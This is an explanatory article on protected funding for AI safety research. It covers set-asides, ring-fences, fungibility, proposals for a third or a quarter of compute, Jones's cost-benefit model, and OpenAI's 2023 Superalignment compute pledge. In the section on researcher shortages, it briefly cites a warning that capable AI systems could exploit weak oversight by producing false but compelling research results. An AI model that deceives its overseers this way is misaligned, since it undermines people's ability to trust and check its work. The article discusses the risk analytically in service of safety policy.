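# Protected funding for AI safety research: set-asides, dedicated funds and safeguards against cuts

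## What protected funding means and why safety research might need it

Protected funding for AI safety research is money or computing power that a company, government or donor has promised under a rule that makes the promise hard to take back. The rule may be part of a statute, contract or trust deed, or it may only be a published policy. Few such arrangements exist for AI safety so far. Most of what is known about how well they hold up comes from other fields, such as foreign aid and drug regulation, where governments have been reserving money for specific purposes for much longer.

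Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, testing models for dangerous abilities, and finding ways to contain a model that misbehaves. Capability research aims to make AI systems more capable. Both need compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Companies often measure compute in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour).

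*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of how a leading AI company might divide its chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A chip used for safety research in a given hour earns no revenue in that hour and does not help train a stronger model. Gan's starting scenario assumes that capability research gets 50 percent of compute, customers 45 percent and safety 5 percent. The safety share is close to the one figure a company has published.

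Safety research and capability research overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define capability work in a way that companies could not easily game. They concluded that no classification could sort every activity correctly, and chose to count doubtful work as capability.

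### Who pays now

AI companies fund safety research out of their own budgets, and outsiders can see little of this spending. The clearest figures are for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Josh You's data note for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026).

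Multiplying these figures gives between $1 billion and $2 billion of safety compute a year. The estimate is crude because the figures come from different months and the 73 percent includes free users and internal use as well as research. It also leaves out salaries, which matter because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes this caveat from Anthropic.

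Government sums are smaller. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to about $161 million.

Coefficient Giving, a foundation that draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is by far the largest donor. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of donors in the field, estimates the foundation's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. The digest's totals for all donors are a little over half a billion dollars for 2025 and roughly $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one donor passes it to another. Stan (2026) points out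 in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that much of the expected growth depends on AI companies selling shares to the public.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, one author's count of the field's money and publications, ranks the funders differently, with government funding overtaking philanthropy around 2023. That is hard to reconcile with a single donor giving $400 million in 2025, probably because the two counts include different things. On either count, one company's safety compute looks worth about as much as everything donors expect to give in 2026, so a rule that binds only governments and donors would leave out much of the total funding.

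### Why safety research may be underfunded

The argument that AI safety research is underfunded has to rest on incentives, because a low figure does not show that spending is too low. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the investment in such roles a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. These comparisons do not show how much another researcher would achieve.

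Whoever pays for AI safety captures only part of the benefit, which weakens the incentive to fund it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, treats this as an ordinary market failure, because many harms from AI fall on third parties and are not included in the developer's costs. It gives the example of fake intimate images made with AI, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harms. Rivals can also benefit from a developer's safety research. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, its rivals can use the method without having paid for the failed attempts that came before. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because it has large upfront costs and others can use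 the results. It describes the output of a joint safety research programme as "essentially a public good", the economist's term for something that people can use without paying and without using it up.

Competition makes this worse. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset have similar reasons to hurry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI systems to build their own successors. A safety team inside such a company competes for chips with the project that management says the business depends on.

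Safety research may also need protection because its costs are immediate, while its benefits are uncertain and come later, perhaps as an accident that never happens. Yet late spending is a poor substitute for early spending, because knowledge gained early can protect every model that follows. In a scenario from Gan's model that assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a constant safety share paid for by customers cuts the chance to about 58 percent. Moving more of the safety work to the start, at the same cost to customers, cuts it to 51 percent. These figures depend on assumed risks and are not forecasts, but it makes sense that earlier work would reduce the risk more.

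The evidence for this is mostly theoretical, with support from other industries. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites economic research finding that firms tend to underinvest in safety where fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and competition is strong. The report says the AI market fits this description, but notes that direct studies of safety investment in AI are lacking.

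### Why a promise to pay is easy to break

Underfunding alone would justify a larger budget. The case for also protecting that budget is that organisations tend to promise resources when they have plenty and have to deliver them when they are short.

Suppose a company owns 100 units of compute and promises 10% of its compute to safety research. Customers want 60 units and capability researchers want 25, so the promise displaces nothing. Two years later the company owns 400 units, but customers and capability researchers together want 500. The promised 10% is now 40 units, all of which could go to paying customers or training runs. Even a sincere promise can fail at this point, because the people who decide whether to keep it are the same people who would bear the lost revenue and delayed research.

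Conditions inside the leading companies resemble the second stage of this example. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, and notes that the company says demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chips used for safety research are not physically separated from the rest. A company that makes a pledge like OpenAI's in 2023, of 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, therefore has to decide again whether to honor it each time it allocates chips.

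If more capable models are both more dangerous and more valuable, compute for safety research may also be scarcest when that research matters most. Few people are in a position to object when it is cut. The researchers who lose compute work for the company that took it away, and the public, which would have benefited from their work, has no contract to enforce and may never learn of the change. Governments and donors are also tempted to divert funding, though less strongly. A parliament can reverse the previous year's vote, and a foundation can move its money to a cause it considers more urgent.

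### The case that protection is unnecessary

Companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety, because a chatbot that insults customers or invents a refund policy costs its owner money.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, turns this intuition into a model. One provider sells access to a language model to several firms that compete with each other, such as travel agencies running chatbots. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee, after which the firms choose their own safety investment and finally how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is

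c = a + b / N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when training is imperfect, and β measures how quickly more data helps. Investment by the provider raises N for every firm, while a firm's own investment raises N only for itself.

Competition then favours safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each firm invests in safety to get ahead. These firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. This is a real objection to the claim that competition always erodes safety.

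In the same model, the provider pays the whole cost of its investment but recovers only part of the gain through fees, so it may invest too little. This matters because the provider is the company that trains the AI model, and much safety research has to happen there. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency can count complaints and adjust, but no company can learn from a series of catastrophes in the same way. A firm that expects a disaster to bankrupt both it and its rivals also gains no sales by being slightly less likely to cause one. So the commercial argument seems sound for everyday reliability but weak for research on rare and severe harms, which is the focus of most proposals for protected funding.

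Another objection is that money may soon stop being the main constraint on safety research. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) starts from an estimate of roughly $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, with $37 billion to $100 billion a year of potential spending across all causes, and asks how much of it AI safety could use well. If the field lacks experienced researchers more than it lacks funds, protecting more funds will mostly pay for weaker projects. This objection has some force against large new donor commitments but less against reserving compute inside companies, because a grant does not by itself give a researcher access to an unreleased model.

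Protecting funds also has drawbacks. A safeguard against careless cuts also prevents sensible ones, for instance when a line of research has failed. And in Gan's model, every extra unit of safety compute is taken either from customers, who lose services, or from capability research, which delays better models. Anyone who wants to reserve a share for safety has to explain why that loss is justified.

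### The four parts of a protection

Protected funding can take forms as different as a company pledge and a constitutional clause. Four questions make these arrangements easier to compare: where the money comes from, how large the share is, what protects it from cuts, and who checks that it was spent as intended.

Protected funding may come from a company's revenue, general taxation, a charge on an industry or a donor's fortune. A company can also take compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays future models, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives.

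The size is usually stated as a *set-aside*, a share or amount of a budget reserved for one purpose. A percentage is unclear without its *base*, the total it is a percentage of. If research uses 70 percent of a company's compute, then 6 percent of research compute is only about 4 percent of all compute. A fixed amount becomes a smaller share of spending as spending grows. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in 2026, by You's figures. A promise of $40 million a year would have been 9 percent of that spending in 2023 and about 0.1 percent in 2026. A *floor* is an amount or percentage that spending may not fall below.

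Funding is protected when something stops whoever promised it from changing course. This is usually a *ring-fence*, a rule that forbids moving reserved money or compute to another purpose. Without one, a set-aside is little more than a plan. How strong a ring-fence is depends on who can remove it. A chief executive can reverse a company policy quickly, while amending a constitution normally takes much more agreement.

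The check lets an outsider tell whether the spending happened. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But an auditor who can see that chips are running still has to find out what they are being used for, and Gan notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder than confirming that the chips are running.

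Even an honest check that labelled money was spent as promised can fail to show whether total spending on that purpose rose. Money given for one purpose frees other money, a property called *fungibility*, so a labelled sum need not raise the total. Suppose a laboratory spends 10 units of its own money on safety, and a donor gives it 5 more, labelled for safety. The laboratory spends all 5 as promised but moves 4 of its own to capability research, so its total safety spending rises by only 1.

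| | Laboratory's own money | Labelled money | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| What the donor expected | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| What happened | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Safety gains 1. The ring-fence around the 5 held perfectly, and an auditor who followed the donor's money would find nothing wrong.

*Additionality* is the extent to which a set-aside raises spending above what it would have been otherwise. In this case it is 1 out of 5, or 20 percent. A floor of 10 under the laboratory's own spending would have blocked the withdrawal, but in a growing organisation it would not ensure that the whole gift was additional. Suppose the laboratory had planned to raise its own safety budget to 13 but left it at 10 when it received the gift. The total would be 15, as the donor expected, without any cut, but safety would have gained only 2. To discover this, the donor would need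 to know about a budget that the laboratory never adopted.

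## How large a share should go to safety research

Proposals for the size of a safety set-aside range from a quarter of a company's compute to a third of all spending on AI research, and one economist has argued for at least 1 percent of national income. These are percentages of different things, so a higher percentage does not always mean more safety research. The reasoning behind them also differs widely, and some of it is weak.

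### The call for one third

The best-known figure is a third. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on making AI safe. Its 25 authors include the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. The request is not binding and includes no deadline or method for checking who complies.

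Bengio and colleagues count a broad range of work toward the third. It includes catching models that give false but persuasive answers, keeping models reliable in unfamiliar situations and understanding their inner workings. They also list tests for dangerous abilities, defences against misuse, and methods for reducing bias and reflecting the values of different populations. They describe the aim as "ensuring AI safety and ethical use", which goes well beyond alignment research. A company that already works on reliability and bias for commercial reasons could count much of that work, so it might need less new research to reach a third than one would expect.

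Bengio and colleagues give only one reason for the one-third figure, that safety funding should be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", and they do not calculate it. A third of the budget equals capability spending only if capability research also gets a third and the remaining third goes to something else, such as product development. If capability research gets the remaining two-thirds, it receives twice as much as safety research.

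Their wider argument supports spending more on safety, but it would support a share of 20 percent or 50 percent just as well as a third. They estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They argue that developers cannot solve the open problems simply by training bigger models, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time.

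Current spending is well below a third. The 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic estimates would have to rise more than fivefold. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the US National Science Foundation gave about 6 percent of its AI funding to robustness and about 2 percent each to interpretability and fairness. Privacy research had grown from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. If these categories do not overlap, they total roughly 15 percent, less than half the target even on a broad definition of safety.

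The sums for governments are small by the standards of AI companies. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from a Washington think tank, puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. A third of that is $1.1 billion, about what Anthropic's safety compute may already be worth. CSIS also notes that a national commission on AI recommended in 2021 raising this budget to $16 billion by 2025. The government reached about a fifth of that.

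Some later proposals set the share at a quarter instead of a third, including a legal minimum proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This is not necessarily a reduction, because at a company that uses 70 percent of its compute for research, a quarter of all compute is slightly more than a third of research compute.

### Weighing the cost against the lives at risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tried to calculate the right amount to spend. Jones treats the risk that AI kills everyone much like the risk of dying in a pandemic. During Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount, and bases the calculation on the value of a life that US agencies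 use when they write safety rules. That value is about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (around $85,000).

In the model, a typical person lives through one period, ten years in the baseline case, at the end of which AI may cause human extinction. The person divides income y between consumption c and spending on safety x, and more spending lowers the probability of extinction, δ(x). The problem is to choose x so as to maximise

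u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, V is the value of the life that follows if the person survives, and β discounts the future slightly. At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is what that dollar gains by making survival more likely. If the gain is larger, the person should spend more on safety. Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, s, that should go to reducing the risk:

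s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The first term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The others are the remaining risk, δ, and the value of a person's remaining life measured in consumption, v. For a rough estimate, Jones sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent. Dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 a year gives a v of about 180. Multiplying the three terms implies that about 1.8 percent of income should go to safety.

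The full model replaces the guess about η with a curve. Jones assumes that only half of the 1 percent risk can be removed, and that each amount spent equal to a year's GDP would halve the removable risk that remains. On these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
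|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| Extinction risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk at most, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Optimal spending rises most when future people are counted and falls most when spending is assumed to remove little of the risk. Jones calculates that it falls to zero if either the removable share of the risk or the effect of spending on it is a fifth of the baseline value. To allow for uncertainty about all the inputs together, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

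Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts the more cautious figure of 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly eight times Anthropic's total compute spending at its 2026 rate. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

### A problem with the units

Working the baseline through in dollars casts doubt on these results. Suppose everyone gives up a full year's consumption, $56,000 each. By assumption this removes half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. The benefit per person is

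0.25% × $10,000,000 = $25,000

Each person pays $56,000 for something worth $25,000. The first dollars spent achieve more than later ones in this model, but even the first dollar buys only about 62 cents' worth of safety. On these numbers the best amount to spend is zero, yet the model gives an optimum of 15.8 percent.

The same conflict appears in Jones's own text. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk.

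The cause seems to be a mix-up of time units. The model treats spending as a share of income over a ten-year period, but it values a life at 180 years of consumption. The value should be 18 ten-year periods, so the model overstates the benefit of safety spending by a factor of ten. The simulations use the same equations, and with the correction, optimal spending would be zero in many more of them. This applies to the March 2025 version. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

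After the correction, large spending can still make sense if the risk is higher. The 8.3 percent in the table now corresponds to an extinction risk of 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and the 15.8 percent to a risk of 10 percent. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worth its cost only if the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Many experts put the risk above that. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, although those answers were not limited to the next ten years.

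The correction also weakens Jones's claim that the present generation's self-interest is enough to justify the spending. On the baseline assumptions, it is no longer enough at a 1 percent risk, though also counting one future generation would justify spending a few percent of GDP. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the welfare of distant generations. The correction does not refute them, because Jones's baseline makes the very pessimistic assumption that spending a whole year of American output would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. If some safety measures reduce risk far more cheaply than that, they can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even when the risk is low.

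### What a $10 billion programme would have to achieve

In *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, the American policy research institute RAND starts from a fixed sum of $10 billion for a possible US programme. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a discussion page about the study, describes the study's method as a break-even analysis across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

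A break-even analysis avoids having to predict how well a programme will work. It takes the cost as given and works out how much the programme would have to achieve to be worth that cost. For a programme that makes a single disaster less likely, the calculation is one division:

required fall in probability = cost of the programme / loss from the disaster

The answer depends heavily on which disaster the programme might prevent. The figures below illustrate this for $10 billion and are not RAND's own thresholds.

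| Loss the programme might prevent | Fall in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| The deaths of all 340 million Americans, at $10 million each | 0.0003 percentage points, or 3 in a million |

A sceptic who considers only the first row would want strong evidence before spending $10 billion, because few research programmes can be relied on to cut the chance of a specific disaster by 10 percentage points. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously needs to believe only that the programme would lower that risk by 3 in a million to justify the same spending. Disagreement about such a programme is therefore likely to be mostly about which disasters are possible, and much less about the quality of the research.

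On Jones's baseline curve, the first $10 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in a million, which falls short of even the threshold of 3 in a million. But Jones chose that curve to describe a country spending a large part of its GDP, and it is a poor guide to the first few billion dollars in a neglected field. Those could achieve far more per dollar if simple and useful projects are still unfunded.

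A programme can also be worth more than it costs and still be a worse use of $10 billion than the alternatives. One statement posted for readers to vote on at Society Speaks is that a large investment in trustworthy AI may take resources from healthcare and education. A programme of $3 billion or $30 billion might also do better than one of $10 billion, which is already about three times what the US government spent on all non-defence AI research in 2025, according to CSIS.

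### A quarter of compute at a set level of capability

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit to using 25 percent of their compute for safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The share would rise further as systems became more capable. If companies will not commit, ptd wants governments to press them to.

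The research group Epoch AI builds the index by combining results from many tests into one scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared. The scale has no natural unit, so a model with 200 points is not twice as capable as one with 100. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 174. In September, Epoch had estimated that the record was rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a model would reach 205 in early 2029.

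Both numbers in the proposal come from a comparison with nuclear power. ptd's lower-bound estimate is that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and 25 percent is the midpoint. The calculation of the 205-point trigger starts from the damage done by the worst accidents. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion, and the damage from the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169.

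To connect damage with capability, ptd uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is roughly the length of the tasks that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. A doubling of this horizon used to go with a rise of about 5 ECI points. ptd assumes that 5 points also double the danger. The figures then appear to combine as follows:

- Chernobyl did about 156 times as much damage as the Binance hack, taking $4.5 billion as the midpoint for the hack.
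- Reaching 156 times the damage takes about 7.3 doublings.
- At 5 points each, 7.3 doublings are about 36 points, and 169 + 36 = 205.

The damage estimates hardly affect the result. Using $3 billion or $6 billion for the hack moves the trigger to 208 or 203. The assumption that danger doubles every 5 points matters much more. If danger doubled every 3 points, the trigger would be about 191, which AI would reach in early 2028 at the recent pace. If it doubled every 10 points, the trigger would be about 242, which AI would not reach until late 2031. ptd calls this step "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and there is little reason to expect the damage from the worst misuse to rise with the length of a task. The Binance hack also depended on the attackers and on their target's security, neither of which the index measures.

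Even if the arithmetic is right, the trigger also comes too late. It marks the point at which AI could cause damage on the scale of Chernobyl, and safety research takes time to produce results. A company that waited until 205 points to raise its safety share would already need the results of the additional research it was just starting.

The nuclear comparison is also only a rough guide to how large the share should be. Nuclear plants spend money on containment buildings, backup cooling and other equipment that engineers already know how to build, while much of AI safety spending has to go toward finding out what would work. The closer equivalent to a containment building is the compute that companies use to monitor their models for misuse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 4 percent of its compute for such monitoring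 and 4 percent for research that does not advance capabilities. Counting the monitoring as well as the research would double the company's safety share from 4 to 8 percent without adding any research. At best, the nuclear figure shows what one industry spends on safety, which is not necessarily the right amount for another.

ptd does not present 25 percent as enough. The AI Futures Project's model places AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210 points, only 5 points after the trigger. ptd writes that asking for a quarter of compute so late "seems like a bad joke" next to plans that would hold research compute below 20 percent. The argument for asking anyway is political: companies might accept this demand, and having accepted it they would find a stricter one easier to adopt later.

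Larsen and Dean's plan is one of the stricter ones, but it gives safety research less than ptd's 25 percent. It would limit capability research directly. In their example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. A company could instead reach 25 percent by taking compute from serving customers and leaving capability research untouched. It would do more safety research than the company in the example, but it would also keep building stronger models as fast as before.

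### Whether the next unit would be well spent

Two laboratories that devote the same share to safety research can differ widely in how much more they need. Suppose both reserve 10 percent of their compute. In one, safety researchers wait weeks for chips and drop experiments they consider important. In the other, some of the reserved chips sit idle because the team has too few good ideas or people. Raising the share to 15 percent would help the first laboratory but achieve almost nothing in the second.

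The decision depends on the marginal return, the benefit from the next unit of spending. In Jones's model, η represents this return and ranges from about 0.06 to 0.7 across the scenarios. Those values follow from the assumed curve, so they are not evidence about real safety research. Measuring the return would be hard, because when a catastrophe does not happen, there is no record of which project prevented it. Smaller questions are easier to answer, such as whether a team with twice the compute finds more flaws in a model before release. Companies could run such comparisons internally, and the results would be a better guide to the next funding increase than an analogy with another industry.

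More compute also needs people who can use it. A quarter of Anthropic's compute would be worth about $10 billion a year. If everyone working on AI safety would fit on one transatlantic flight, as Olson suggested, and the flight carried 400 people, that would be about $25 million per person from one company alone. Some experiments are that expensive, but a field of that size probably could not plan and check enough of them to use all the compute well.

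More than 3,700 people applied for one AI policy fellowship, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, so a lack of interest does not seem to be what limits the field's growth. But the number of applicants does not show how many of them could lead a research project, and the fellowship trains people for policy work, not technical research. New researchers also need experienced supervisors, which limits how quickly the field can grow however much money it has.

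AI systems may ease the shortage of researchers by doing more of the research. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its internal AI research and development, IT之家 reported. If that share keeps growing, a safety team could use far more compute without hiring many more people. But Bengio and colleagues warn that more capable systems can exploit weak oversight by producing false but compelling results. People would still have to check the work, and if a laboratory added compute faster than it added reviewers, it might not be able to trust all the safety research it produced.

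## Company pledges and proposed legal minimums

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for AI safety research. In July 2023 it promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Less than a year later it dissolved the team it had set up for this work.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

The new team, called Superalignment, was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. OpenAI wrote at the time that a superintelligent system could threaten humanity's existence and that nobody knew how to control one. It gave the team four years to find a way to do so.

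For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about six people who knew the team's work and reported that its compute allocation never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI revised its compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for projects that came up between revisions, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

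The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever left, and Leike resigned two days later. That month OpenAI also told the rest of the team, which had included about 25 people, that they would move to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

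Kahn's sources disagree about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, the team's compute depended on who could argue for it inside the company, because the researchers had no way to enforce the public pledge when a manager refused a request.

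OpenAI folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A reasonable argument for mixing the groups is that safety researchers who sit with the people building a model can influence it earlier. But the merger also removed the only group whose compute anyone could have compared with the promised 20 percent.

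In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 2023 compute pledge. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the pledge, and that it "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence, while the 2024 letter referred to AI safety in general, which could include routine work such as training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. The letter also changed the period from four years to "a multi-year period".

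In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to a summary by the business newsletter Tech Brew, they reported that the Superalignment team had received only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. When the magazine asked to speak with OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI had already given its position on the compute in the letter to the senators.

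### How 1 or 2 percent could keep the promise

The reported share and OpenAI's claim to be upholding the pledge can both be true. One of Kahn's sources described three possible readings of the 20 percent and said OpenAI never explained how to calculate it.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips for safety in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Total in chip-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 |
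| 5% every year, adding up to 20% | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| Very little at first, most of it at the end | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 20 |

On the last reading, a team with 2 percent of the compute in its first year was on schedule, and nobody could have shown a breach until 2027. A research team cannot plan around a promise like that because it has to know this year how many chips it will have next year.

The age of the hardware matters too. Suppose a company gives safety research 20 of its 100 chips, but those 20 are old and each of the other 80 does three times as much work in an hour. Safety research then has less than 8 percent of the company's computing power.

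The words "to date" probably mattered most of all, because they fixed the base in July 2023 while the company kept buying chips. If a company's compute grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years the pledged compute makes up this share of the total:

20% / g^t

The table uses the most generous reading, in which safety research gets 20 percent of the July 2023 compute in every year.

| | Compute doubles each year | Triples each year | Quadruples each year |
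|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| July 2024 | 10% | 6.7% | 5% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| July 2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| July 2027 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

These growth rates are illustrative and are not OpenAI's own figures. For comparison, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, according to You's data note for Epoch AI. At that pace, OpenAI could have delivered every promised chip and still been using well under 1 percent of its compute for safety by mid-2026. Many people, including the senators, took the pledge to mean a fifth of the company's compute. The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, and OpenAI restated the narrower base in its reply without pointing out the difference.

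### The terms a pledge needs

OpenAI's pledge had a clear base and a period, which is more than most corporate promises have. The other terms were vague or missing.

| Term | OpenAI's pledge of 2023 | Wording that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute secured by July 2023 | All compute the company uses in the quarter |
| Unit | Not stated | Chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of each chip |
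| Period | Four years | A start date and an end date |
| Schedule | Not stated | A minimum for every quarter |
| Beneficiary | Superintelligence alignment, through a new team and others | Named teams, and a list of work that does not count |
| Who decides | Senior managers | The head of safety assigns the chips, and only the board can reduce the total |
| Who checks | Nobody outside the company | An outside auditor, who publishes the result |
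| What follows a breach | Nothing | The company makes up the shortfall, with a penalty, in the next quarter |

A schedule is the easiest of these to add, and it helps a lot. With a quarterly minimum, Leike could have pointed to a shortfall in October 2023, when Sutskever was still there to argue about it. But the managers who refused the team's requests would also have interpreted the minimum, so the researchers also needed chips they could assign without asking.

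Outside checks matter because the people who know about a breach may have good reasons to keep quiet. When the team dissolved, departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity, their jobs or both. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing its exit paperwork, and the company later confirmed to the senators that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Even so, for most of the pledge's first year, anyone who left and spoke openly about the missing compute could have lost a great deal of money, a risk that an auditor would not have faced.

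Penalties are harder to design, since a company that controls its own chips would be punishing itself. Making up a compute shortfall later is better than nothing, but a poor remedy if early research is worth more than late research. A stronger penalty would bar the company from starting its next large training run until it had delivered the missing compute. That would give the managers who want the new model a reason to keep the safety team supplied.

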